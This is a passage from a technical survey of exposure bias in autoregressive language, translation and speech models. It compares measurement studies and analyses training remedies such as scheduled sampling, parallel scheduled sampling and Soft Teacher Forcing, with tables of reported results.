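He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They gave a language model the first 20 tokens of a Wikipedia article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens that was either real text or text the model had sampled itself. The model then wrote 20 more tokens. If exposure bias does serious harm, these tokens should be clearly better after real text, and the advantage should grow as the prefix gets longer.

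Their first measure, EB-M, is a ratio of quality scores:

$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{score after gold prefixes}}{\text{score after self-generated prefixes}}$$

In their experiment, He and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on half of a 100-million-word Wikipedia dataset and kept the other half as references. The scores included BLEU, which counts short word sequences that the output shares with reference texts, and backward BLEU, which reverses the comparison and falls when the outputs lack variety. When comparing prefixes, a value of 1.00 means that the prefix made no difference, and 1.05 means that real prefixes gave a 5% better score.

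EB-M does not measure whether the generated text fits the prefix, so a second measure, EB-C, looks only at the next-token distribution. EB-C is the model's average distance from the true distribution on its own prefixes, divided by the same average on gold prefixes. Because the true distribution of human text is unknown, the experiment used a trained 16-layer transformer in its place. A 4-layer model was then trained on text sampled from the larger one. The distance was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is at most $\log 2$.

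As a comparison, He and colleagues also shuffled the words of the gold prefixes. The table gives the ratios for three prefix lengths.

| Measure | Prefix compared with gold | 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | Self-generated | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | Self-generated | 1.002 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C | Self-generated | 1.019 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
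| EB-M, BLEU | Shuffled | 1.059 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
| EB-C | Shuffled | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

Conditioning the model on its own prefixes rather than on real text lowers its scores by 1% or 2% at most. Backward BLEU is the only metric on which the loss grows steadily with prefix length, and that loss is still just 1% at 100 tokens. A recurrent network gave similar results, as did a variant that sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens.

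EB-M is weak evidence on its own because it is not very sensitive. Shuffling every word of a 20-token prefix destroys its grammar but lowers the BLEU score of the continuation by only about 6%, so a 1% drop is not negligible. EB-C is more convincing, since shuffling nearly doubles the error while self-generated prefixes raise it by about 1 to 3%. The small model was also a poor copy of the large one, with a much higher loss on real text, so its prefixes could easily have gone wrong.

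Human raters agreed with the automatic scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations 3.61 when the 60-token prefix was real text and 3.59 when the model had generated it. They rated consistency with the prefix 3.93 and 3.80, respectively. Part of the gap in consistency is unavoidable, because a continuation can hardly fit well with a flawed prefix.

He and colleagues first released the paper in 2019 under another title and became more cautious as they revised it. An intermediate version, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, concluded that exposure bias "could be an overestimated problem". The final version reports the same BLEU ratios but says only that the distortion is limited in the setting they studied and may be greater in other tasks. It also points out that a low ratio does not make a good model, because a model that picks every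 word without looking at the earlier ones would score a perfect 1.00.

### Self-recovery

To explain why errors did not build up, He and colleagues proposed that language models have a "self-recovery" ability. They tested this by damaging a prefix, letting the model continue it, and then scoring the next 20 tokens. The longer the model wrote before scoring began, the closer its score came to the score after an intact prefix. This held whether they shuffled the prefix or replaced 30% of its tokens with random words.

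The model recovered fluency, but not necessarily the content. After a shuffled article about an air force officer, it wrote sensible sentences about wing commanders. After a string of random words, it wrote a grammatical passage, unrelated to the prompt, about a death in a city. Both count as recovery in open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable, but a translation or proof that drifts in this way is wrong.

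The swapping method is hard to apply to such tasks. Take the German sentence "wir können das nicht einfach machen", with the reference "It is impossible for us to do that". A model that translates it as "We can't just do that" gets a low BLEU score, even though the translation is good. If the model receives "It is" as its prefix, it will match the reference much better, but only because the prefix reveals part of the reference's wording. A fair test would need a new reference for each self-generated prefix.

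### Excess error with GPT-2

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, using a measure from imitation learning. Their learner was the smallest GPT-2 model, and their expert, or oracle, was a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They gave the learner 50 tokens of an article and had it continue the text to at most 512 tokens in total. At every position, they computed the KL divergence from the oracle's next-token distribution to the learner's.

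Let $\varepsilon$ be the average divergence on gold prefixes and $\varepsilon'$ the average on the learner's own. The excess error is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon' - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \times 100\%$$

For example, if the divergence averages 0.50 on gold prefixes and 0.80 on self-generated ones, the excess error is 60%. A badly chosen token counts only through its effect on the predictions that follow.

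| Decoding method | Excess error | Share of four-token sequences that are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, $k = 5$ | 69.7% | 0.81 |
| Greedy | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Top-p sampling, $p = 0.94$ | 48.7% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling, $k = 100$ | 35.4% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 0.16 |

Top-k sampling draws from the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so that unlikely tokens come up more often. In human text, the share of repeats was 0.03. (A caption elsewhere in the paper puts the excess for greedy decoding at over 70%, which doesn't match the table.)

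Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as nearly quadratic because the excess percentage rose almost linearly with length. The increase was still far below the theoretical worst case, which would multiply the total error by the number of tokens, here several hundred. The measured totals were at most 1.7 times what they would have been without accumulation, so GPT-2 came far closer to full recovery from its errors than to none.

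Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, does not measure this effect. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out text. In the earlier translation example, the three losses average 0.728, so the perplexity is about 2.07. The model always receives gold prefixes in this calculation, and the decoding method does not affect the result. GPT-2's perplexity on the Wikipedia test set is 37.5 for every decoding method, while its excess error ranges from 25% to 70% depending on the method.

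Across different lengths, log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the error on gold prefixes, but only at 0.40 with the per-token error on self-generated prefixes. The first correlation was bound to be high because log perplexity and the error on gold prefixes differ only by a term that does not depend on the model.

Arora and colleagues also argue that accumulated error causes the poor text that GPT-2 writes under greedy decoding. The table supports a link, since the sampling methods have less excess error and much less repetition. However, beam search has more excess error than greedy decoding but repeats itself less. People do not always choose the most probable next word, so greedy decoding would produce untypical prefixes even from a perfect model. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from the decoding rule rather than from training.

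### Why the two results differ

EB-C and the excess error both compare a model's distance from a reference distribution on the two kinds of prefix, so an excess of 39% corresponds to a ratio of 1.39, but the studies differ in nearly everything else.

| | He and colleagues, EB-C | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | 4-layer transformer trained on the reference model's text | GPT-2 as released |
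| Reference distribution | 16-layer transformer | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia |
| Distance | Bounded (Jensen–Shannon) | Unbounded (KL) |
| Decoding | Plain sampling | Six methods |
| Where measured | One position, after at most 100 prefix tokens | All positions, up to 512 tokens |
| Extra error on own prefixes | About 1–3% | 25–70% |

Decoding explains only part of the disagreement. With plain sampling in both studies, the figures are still about 1–3% and 39%.

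The choice of distance probably matters a lot. Suppose the reference gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the model gives the first token 0.05 on a gold prefix and 0.0005 on a prefix it generated. The KL divergence rises almost fourfold, from 0.83 to 3.11, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises only by half, from 0.14 to 0.21. A few prefixes on which the model gives a likely token almost no probability can therefore dominate Arora and colleagues' average while hardly affecting EB-C.

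The reference distributions are also not equally reliable. In He and colleagues' experiment, the 16-layer model generated the training data, so it is the correct standard for any prefix. A fine-tuned GPT-2 only approximates how people write. It was trained on little text like the loops that greedy decoding produces, so its predictions there may be no better than the learner's. The released GPT-2 was also trained on general web pages, so Wikipedia prefixes did not come from its training distribution.

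Length also favours a larger figure in the second study, because the excess was still growing at several hundred tokens. The two papers differ in all these respects at once, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributes. For ordinary sampling of about a hundred tokens, He and colleagues' small effect is the better estimate. The effect can be much larger with greedy decoding over longer passages, but how much larger depends on the measure.

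### Translation outside the training domain

A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the words it has already generated. If it relies too heavily on the generated words, an early mistake can lead to errors in the rest of the translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that this happens mainly with unfamiliar text. They trained German–English models on medical documents and tested them on medical text, IT manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles.

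Annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but had nothing to do with the source. Hallucinations made up 1–2% of translations on medical text and 33–35% on the other four domains. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", which would suit a medicine leaflet.

To test how much exposure bias contributes to hallucinations under domain shift, Wang and Sennrich continued training with minimum risk training, which scores translations sampled from the model itself. BLEU barely changed on medical text but rose by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the other domains, where the share of hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for another. Exposure bias thus seems to account for roughly a fifth of the hallucinations under domain shift. This estimate is uncertain because the new objective also rewards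 BLEU directly, which could help for other reasons.

Wang and Sennrich also tested why a translation that starts wrong can continue that way. For each out-of-domain source sentence, they compared the probabilities of its correct translation with those of a random medical sentence of the same length. The likelihood-trained model gave the correct translation higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a wrong translation was at no further disadvantage once it had begun. On medical text, the correct translation's advantage at the start was much larger, which made a wrong opening unlikely.

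This also helps explain why beam search can give worse translations when it considers more candidates. A wider beam keeps more candidates with poor openings, and some of them end up with the highest total probability. For one likelihood-trained model, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with a single candidate to 39% with 50.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, directly measured how much a translation model relies on its earlier output. Their method passes the predicted token's score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs that produced it. The shares of all source tokens and all earlier output tokens together add up to 1. They applied the method to an English–French model trained on a million sentence pairs.

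The model relied more on the source when given its own prefixes than when given reference prefixes. A simple account of exposure bias would predict the opposite. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because models generate simpler sentences than people write, with fewer rare words and less reordering, which makes it easier to identify which source words come next.

When the model was given the opening of an unrelated French sentence, the source sentence's share of influence on its predictions dropped sharply at every position. Even one unrelated token caused this. The model had in effect stopped translating and begun continuing the French text. Minimum risk training reduced the problem, which fits Wang and Sennrich's results.

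The contrast with self-recovery is smaller than it looks, because He and colleagues required only that a language model return to fluent text after a damaged prefix. A translation model may do that and no longer be translating the source sentence. Random prefixes are also a much harsher test than a model's usual mistakes, and the results on self-generated prefixes suggest that familiar text seldom triggers this failure.

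### Repetition loops

The clearest case of a model failing to recover comes from greedy decoding. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, had GPT-2 continue web pages from their first 50 tokens. About 93% of the outputs ended in a loop of repeated words with greedy decoding, compared with fewer than 1% with sampling.

If exposure bias causes the loops, the model should make mistakes before the loop begins, and those mistakes should put it in a state unlike any that real text produces. Chiang and Chen tested both predictions. They compared 50 generated passages, cut off just before the loop, with the real text from the same pages. They correctly identified the generated passage in 78% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

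For the second sign, they counted how many hidden representations of real text lay close to each representation of generated text. As the output grew longer, this count fell quickly under greedy decoding but only slightly under sampling. Around ten tokens before a loop began, the count dropped below that for real text at the same position.

They then examined why the model stays in a loop. They repeated a sentence one to three times after some ordinary text and measured how closely GPT-2's continuation matched it, with a score of 1 meaning an exact copy.

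| Times the sentence appears | Sentence from a loop | First sentence of an article | Last sentence of an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Repeating any sentence makes another repetition more likely, and sentences taken from loops have this effect from the start. Each pass through the loop therefore makes the next one more likely, much as in the earlier example of a model that never recovers.

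Chiang and Chen conclude only that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. Their explanation requires both signs, but finding them doesn't prove it. Other researchers have suggested that transformers have a built-in tendency to repeat, or that repetition is common in human language. Any explanation also has to include the decoding rule, because the same network produces almost no loops under sampling.

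### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The language models in the studies above were either trained from scratch or used as released. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for fine-tuned models. They trained small models that answer questions about images, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as teachers, and measured excess error with the teacher as the reference. After supervised fine-tuning, the excess rose quickly and then levelled off at about 30%. Models also trained to match the teacher's predictions on gold prefixes did no better.

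The levelling off matters as much as the 30% figure. If the excess stays at a fixed percentage, total error still grows in proportion to length, just at a higher rate than it would without accumulation. In Arora and colleagues' measurements, however, the percentage kept growing.

Chen and colleagues' own method also trains the student on the teacher's predictions after a token the student has sampled. It kept the excess within 10% of zero in either direction and, used alone, raised the average score on six benchmarks from 64.3 to 66.4. Answers on those benchmarks are mostly a word or a multiple-choice option, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate, so the higher scores may come more from the teacher's additional guidance.

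These figures do not carry over easily to long reasoning traces or to agents that work through many steps. The test passages in He et al. ended at 140 tokens, including the prompt, and those in Arora et al. ended at 512. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and explicitly correct an earlier step. Comparing next-token distributions in short passages does not test whether a model can make such corrections.

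The effect can be far larger in audio. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to remove noise from recordings by turning noisy audio tokens into clean ones. They measured intelligibility by running speech recognition on the output and comparing the transcript with that of the clean recording. The table gives the percentage of words that differed for three ways of tokenizing sound.

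| Audio tokens | Gold prefixes | Own prefixes | Own prefixes, after a partial fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 |
| DAC | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 |
| WavLM | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

The error rate doubles for the first two. Both represent each moment of sound with four tokens that the model predicts at once, so at least one is more likely to be wrong. Turning off teacher forcing for the last five passes through the training data partly fixed the problem.

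Some of the gap arises because clean earlier tokens make the next one much easier to predict, as in the "It is impossible" example. Comparing against a model that doesn't use its earlier output avoids this problem. With EnCodec tokens, such a model had an error rate of 30.2%. The model that used its own output had an error rate of 37.5% before the fix and 24.0% after it, so exposure bias had initially more than cancelled out the benefit of using earlier tokens.

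Training on a model's own prefixes doesn't always help, however. In *S²LMR*, Hu and Ji (2026) studied a retriever, which searches a long document for the passages needed to answer a question. It picks passages one at a time, based on those it has already found. They compared a retriever trained with an existing method, which uses the model's own earlier picks as the prefix, with a matched model trained on the correct passages.

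On documents of about 10 million tokens, the model trained on its own picks ranked a wrong passage above the right one at the first pick in 12% of cases, against 4% for the model trained on gold prefixes. Hu and Ji attribute this to noisy supervision, since after a wrong early pick the later steps train on a misleading history. Exposure bias cannot affect the first pick, which has no prefix. Training on faulty prefixes still made that pick worse, presumably because the same network makes every pick. The task needed only three picks, so errors had little chance to accumulate, and training on its own mistakes could help the retriever less than it could help a model that generates hundreds of tokens.

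## Mixing the model's own tokens into the training input

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling in 2015. It replaces some tokens in the training input with the model's own, to prepare the model for prefixes it generates itself. The targets are still the reference tokens, so unlike DAgger, the method needs no expert to decide what should follow a mistake. However, some of those targets no longer fit the changed prefix.

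### Scheduled sampling step by step

Scheduled sampling builds a mixed prefix $\tilde{y}$ one token at a time. At each position $t$ of a training example:

1. The model computes its next-token distribution from the input and the mixed prefix so far.
2. The loss grows by $-\log p$ of the reference token $y_t$.
3. A biased coin decides which token joins the prefix. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is the reference token. Otherwise it is the model's own token, either drawn from the distribution in step 1 or simply the most probable one.

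The loss for the whole example is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{y}_{1:t-1}, x)$$

In the earlier French example, the coin might select the model's own token at the second position, and the model might draw "mangent". It then has to predict the full stop after "Ils mangent" instead of after "Ils regardent".

$\varepsilon = 1$ gives teacher forcing, and $\varepsilon = 0$ reproduces the conditions of generation. An untrained model would fill the prefix with nonsense, so Bengio and colleagues start with $\varepsilon$ near 1 and lower it during training. They suggest three schedules for $\varepsilon$, where $i$ is the number of updates so far. The values below use $k = 1$, $c = 0.0001$ and a floor of 0.1 for linear decay; $k = 0.9998$ for exponential decay; and $k = 1000$ for inverse sigmoid decay.

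| Schedule | $\varepsilon_i$ | $i = 0$ | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\max(\varepsilon_{\min},\, k - ci)$ | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Exponential | $k^i$ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Inverse sigmoid | $k / (k + e^{i/k})$ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Bengio and colleagues did not pass a gradient through the discrete choice of a sampled token. Suppose the model samples "mangent" and this leads to a high loss at later positions. The update trains the model to continue better after "mangent", but the later losses don't make the model less likely to choose that word. Only the loss at the word's own position does, and it would lower the probability of a harmless synonym just as much. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) cites a 2017 finding that the method therefore can't distinguish a local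 error from one that causes a series of later errors.

### Captioning results and two controls

Bengio and colleagues' main test was image captioning. They trained a small recurrent network on 75,000 images with five human captions each, using inverse sigmoid decay, and tested it on 5,000 more. The three scores below measure overlap with the human captions.

| Tokens in the training prefix | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
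|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Same method, but with uniformly random words | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| The model's own throughout | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

The third row shows results with random words in place of the model's own tokens, a test of whether any noise in the prefix would help as much. Random words gave 0.4 of the 1.8-point gain in BLEU-4 and 1.4 of the 2.6-point gain in CIDEr. The model's own tokens therefore help more than random words, though how much more depends on the metric.

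The last row shows that the model can't learn the task from its own tokens alone. Flipping the coin once per caption, so that each prefix was either all reference or all model output, gave results just as poor. Bengio and colleagues think this is because consecutive errors amplify each other early in training.

Bengio and colleagues used scheduled sampling in their winning entry to the 2015 MSCOCO captioning competition. In parsing, where the network writes out the grammatical tree of a sentence, the method raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.5 to 88.1. Because they had only 40,000 training sentences, they could not tell whether it had reduced the mismatch between training and generation or just reduced overfitting.

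### Targets that no longer fit

Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw in step 2. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the mixed prefix is "I took a walk". The fifth reference token is "walk", so the update trains the model to write "I took a walk walk".

With DAgger, an expert would look at the actual prefix and might end the sentence there. But Ranzato and colleagues note that for text, computing the best next word after an arbitrary prefix is generally intractable. Like Data as Demonstrator, a 2015 method for time series, scheduled sampling instead always uses the reference value for that step as the target. This makes sense for a measured quantity such as a car's position, because the reference value brings a slightly wrong prediction back to the true path. But in a sentence, one missing word misaligns all the later targets.

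### Huszár's proof of inconsistency

A training objective is consistent if minimising it recovers the true distribution, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling, unlike maximum likelihood, is not consistent.

His proof uses sequences of two tokens. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the model, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the two tokens. If the coin keeps the first reference token, the second prediction is ordinary maximum-likelihood training. If the model's own token $z$ replaces it, the second target still comes from the reference, whose first token the model never saw. The target then has no connection to $z$ and follows the overall distribution $P_2$ of second tokens. With unlimited data, training minimises

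$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \| Q_1) + \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1} \mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z} \| Q_{2|z}) + (1-\varepsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1} \mathrm{KL}(P_2 \| Q_{2|z})$$

The second term pulls the model towards the correct distribution after $z$, and the third pulls it towards a distribution that ignores $z$.

For example, suppose half the references are "one dog" and half are "two dogs". When the coin keeps "one", the next target is always "dog". When the model has inserted "one" itself, the target is "dog" only half the time, because the reference is equally likely to be "two dogs". The best predicted probability of "dog" after "one" is therefore $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)/2$.

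| $\varepsilon$ | Probability of "dog" after "one" | Outputs such as "one dogs" or "two dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

A model that never wrote "one dogs" would have an infinite loss for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

As $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, the best model learns which tokens are common at each position and does not use the prefix. Huszár describes such a network as using its internal state merely as a counter. It would recover well from mistakes, but only because its predictions do not depend on the tokens it has already generated.

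Huszár speculated that the method won the captioning competition because training had stopped before it converged. The method might then have improved on maximum likelihood through a lucky combination of early stopping, random restarts, network design and schedule.

The proof matters less when the input largely determines the output. If each input has exactly one correct output, the input and the position together determine every token. A model that ignores the prefix can then, in principle, still predict every token correctly, so the inconsistency disappears. Parsing comes close to this case, since most sentences have only one correct tree. A story prompt allows many more valid outputs, so wrong targets would do more damage there.

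Huszár also disagreed about what causes the poor samples. He argued that people judge a sample by how plausible it looks, which corresponds to the reverse KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence, so a model too simple to fit the data spreads some of its probability over sequences that never occur. On this account, such a model would produce implausible text even without a mismatch between the prefixes it sees in training and in generation.

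### Two passes for transformers

The original algorithm has to process tokens in order, because each mixed token depends on the ones before it. That costs little in a recurrent network, but it removes the parallel training that makes transformers fast. Mihaylova and Martins (2019), in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*, replaced the loop with two passes through the same network:

1. The first pass receives the gold prefixes and predicts a token at every position in parallel.
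2. A coin flip at each position chooses between the reference token and the prediction.
3. The second pass receives the mixed sequence and computes the loss against the reference tokens.

On two language pairs, Mihaylova and Martins only came close to the quality of teacher forcing. The procedure still caught on, partly because two parallel passes are much faster than generating token by token, as *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) notes.

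With this shortcut, the model makes each first-pass prediction after a gold prefix, so neighbouring predictions may not fit together. For example, if the reference is "We should comply with the rule", the model may predict "abide" after "We should" and will probably predict "with" after "We should comply". Inserting both gives "We should abide with", although a model that had actually written "abide" would probably continue with "by".

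Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, reduce this problem by repeating the prediction and mixing steps. In each new pass, the model predicts from the mixed sequence of the previous pass. They prove that if the model's tokens always replace the reference tokens, and there are at least as many passes as tokens, the result follows the same distribution as ordinary sampling, because the first token is a true sample after one pass, the second after two, and so on.

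In a dialogue task, training with a single pass ran at 35 steps per second, compared with 47 for teacher forcing and 0.13 for the original sequential method. Extra passes did not clearly improve BLEU, which averaged 14.55 with one pass, 14.33 with five and 14.55 with ten.

Duckworth and colleagues also varied how often the model's tokens replaced the reference tokens. The table shows one-pass results for dialogue and for small images generated pixel by pixel. The image score, FID, measures the distance between generated and real images.

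| Chance of using the model's token | Dialogue, BLEU (higher is better) | Images, FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (teacher forcing) | 14.11 | 52.4 |
| 10% | not tested | 64.9 |
| 25% | 14.13 | 48.9 |
| 50% | 14.55 | 41.5 |
| 75% | 14.06 | 43.4 |
| 100% | 5.63 | 98.4 |

The collapse at 100% fits Huszár's analysis. Bengio and colleagues saw a similar collapse and blamed the difficulty of learning from an untrained model's output. That explanation is less likely here because these runs had a warm-up period. The objective is also inconsistent at 50%, yet both scores improved. With limited data and training time, a model can apparently gain more from training on its own tokens than it loses from wrong targets.

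The gains in text were small, however. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 1.6 BLEU in dialogue, but the best average in its results table is only 0.6 above teacher forcing. In summarisation with greedy decoding, a base-sized transformer improved from 20.2 to 22.1 in ROUGE-2, a measure of shared word pairs. A larger model gained only 0.2, and with beam search it lost 0.6.

Gains are small partly because the model's token often matches the reference token it replaces. If a well-trained model picks the reference token 80% of the time, a 50% replacement rate changes only one token in ten. *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) identifies this drift back towards teacher forcing as a weakness of standard scheduled sampling and bases the schedule on the model's confidence. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation*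 (2021) instead varies the replacement rate by position in the sentence and reports gains on three translation tasks.

### Choosing which words to insert

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to insert words that fit the reference better. They call these oracle words, although the words come from the model being trained rather than from an expert.

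The simplest oracle word is the model's most probable word at each position. Zhang and colleagues add Gumbel noise to the scores before picking the highest, which is equivalent to sampling and gives more varied words.

Their sentence-level version takes the oracle words from a whole translation. Beam search produces three candidates, and the method uses the one with the highest BLEU score against the reference. Each candidate must be as long as the reference so that their positions match. The search therefore cannot end a sentence early, and it adds the end token once the candidate reaches the reference's length.

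In the "comply with" example, plain scheduled sampling might insert "abide" and then train the model to predict "with", producing "abide with the rule". Zhang and colleagues call this overcorrection. A sentence-level oracle might instead choose "We should abide by the rule". The target after "abide" is still the wrong word, "with", but the targets after "abide by", "the" and "rule", are correct. The method reduces the number of bad targets but does not eliminate them.

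The table gives BLEU scores for their full method, which combines the sentence-level oracle with noise.

| Training method | Chinese–English, recurrent | Chinese–English, transformer | English–German, recurrent | English–German, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 37.73 | 47.21 | 25.82 | 27.34 |
| Scheduled sampling | 38.94 | not reported | 26.50 | 28.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40.09 | 48.72 | 27.41 | 28.65 |

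It also beat MIXER, Ranzato and colleagues' method of mixing the likelihood loss with a reward. For the recurrent Chinese–English model, adding only noise to the word-level version raised its score from 38.94 to 39.50. Switching to the sentence-level oracle, which chooses better words, helped about as much, reaching 39.56 without noise.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to less exposure bias, but their evidence is weak. On 1,000 training sentences, their model gave 65% of the reference words a higher probability than the baseline did, but almost any better translation model would do the same. If the method mainly prevented errors from accumulating, one would also expect the gains to rise steadily with sentence length, and they didn't. The baseline did show signs of overfitting, with its training loss still falling after its validation score peaked, and the new method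 reduced this.

### Differentiable relaxations

Another group of methods restores the missing gradient by replacing the discrete choice of a token with a weighted average of embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens in the network. If the model gives "regardent" a probability of 0.6 and "observent" 0.4, the next input can be 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second. If more weight on "regardent" would lower a later loss, a gradient step can increase the 0.6 directly.

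Ranzato and colleagues used this idea in their End-to-End BackProp baseline, which keeps the $k$ most probable words, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and averages their embeddings. *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) averages over the vocabulary. In its warm-up scheme, the chance of using the average instead of the reference embedding rises linearly from 0 to 1 during training.

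These averages solve the gradient problem but not the target problem, since the loss still uses the reference token as the target at each position. They also introduce a new mismatch, because in ordinary generation the model receives a single token at each step, not an average.

### Soft Teacher Forcing

Most of the experiments so far trained models from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already produces sensible text, so there is less need to keep nonsensical tokens out of its input early in training. WeChat's translation team used scheduled sampling when fine-tuning its system for the WMT20 competition. *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) adds a penalty on changes to important weights.

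Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, returned to averaged embeddings for fine-tuning language models. In their method, published in October 2026, each update has four steps:

1. The model reads the gold sequence in one parallel pass and computes its next-token distribution at every position.
2. At each answer position, the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, forms a soft token.
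3. The new input is $\alpha$ times the soft token plus $1 - \alpha$ times the reference embedding, with a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
4. A second pass reads these inputs and computes the usual loss on the reference tokens.

If $\alpha = 0.3$ and the model gives the reference token a probability of 0.25, that token has a weight of $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.775$ in the new input. The other tokens share the remaining 0.225 in proportion to their probabilities. Fahes and colleagues draw $\alpha$ from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, so most values are more extreme than 0.3, with about 81% below 0.1 or above 0.9.

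Unlike the relaxations above, Soft Teacher Forcing does not backpropagate through the first pass. The soft tokens only change the model's input and provide no signal about which earlier choices caused later errors.

Fahes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma2-2B on four sets of mathematics problems with worked solutions. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over five runs.

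| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 44.70 | 14.44 | 59.86 | 38.19 |
| Label smoothing | 41.53 | 15.16 | 59.73 | 39.05 |
| Scheduled sampling | 46.38 | 15.04 | 59.78 | 39.45 |
| Soft Teacher Forcing | 49.28 | 16.20 | 61.49 | 42.06 |

Label smoothing softens the target instead of the input by moving a little probability from the target token to all the others. Scheduled sampling here uses Mihaylova and Martins' two-pass method, with blends of the five most probable tokens. It gained 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but on the other sets it differed from teacher forcing by less than the variation between runs.

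Soft Teacher Forcing did best on all four test sets. The GSM8K result is the most convincing because the method also gained 2.1 to 4.1 points there with six other Gemma, Llama and Mistral models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The AQuA result is less certain because the test has only 254 questions, so a gain of 3.9 points amounts to about ten answers.

Fahes and colleagues also chose the best training length for each method. Training length affected the comparison on Gemma3-1B, where Soft Teacher Forcing was 0.5 points worse than teacher forcing after 5,000 updates but 3.8 points better after 10,000.

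On GSM8K, adding random noise to the embeddings gave at most 45.6%, so noise alone cannot explain the gain. Using only soft tokens gave 44.7%, the same as teacher forcing. Choosing between the reference embedding and a soft token by coin flip gave 48.6%, close to the full method, but on MATH it gave 13.4%, below teacher forcing. Fahes and colleagues normally draw $\alpha$ once per sequence for MATH. If they did so here too, each sequence had either all or none of its answer tokens replaced, which is the arrangement that had already failed in captioning.

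It is not clear that the method works by reducing exposure bias. Fahes and colleagues measured accuracy, not how predictions change between gold and self-generated prefixes. They also tried computing the soft tokens in sequence, each from the ones before, which is closer to real generation, but accuracy fell as the number of steps grew beyond a few. If the model benefited mainly from training on its own prefixes, more realistic prefixes should have helped. Fahes and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning works best when it stays close to the teacher forcing used in pre-training.

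The second pass makes training take 42% longer and use 14% more memory. All the tests were in mathematics and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### Self-conditioned training for latent reasoning

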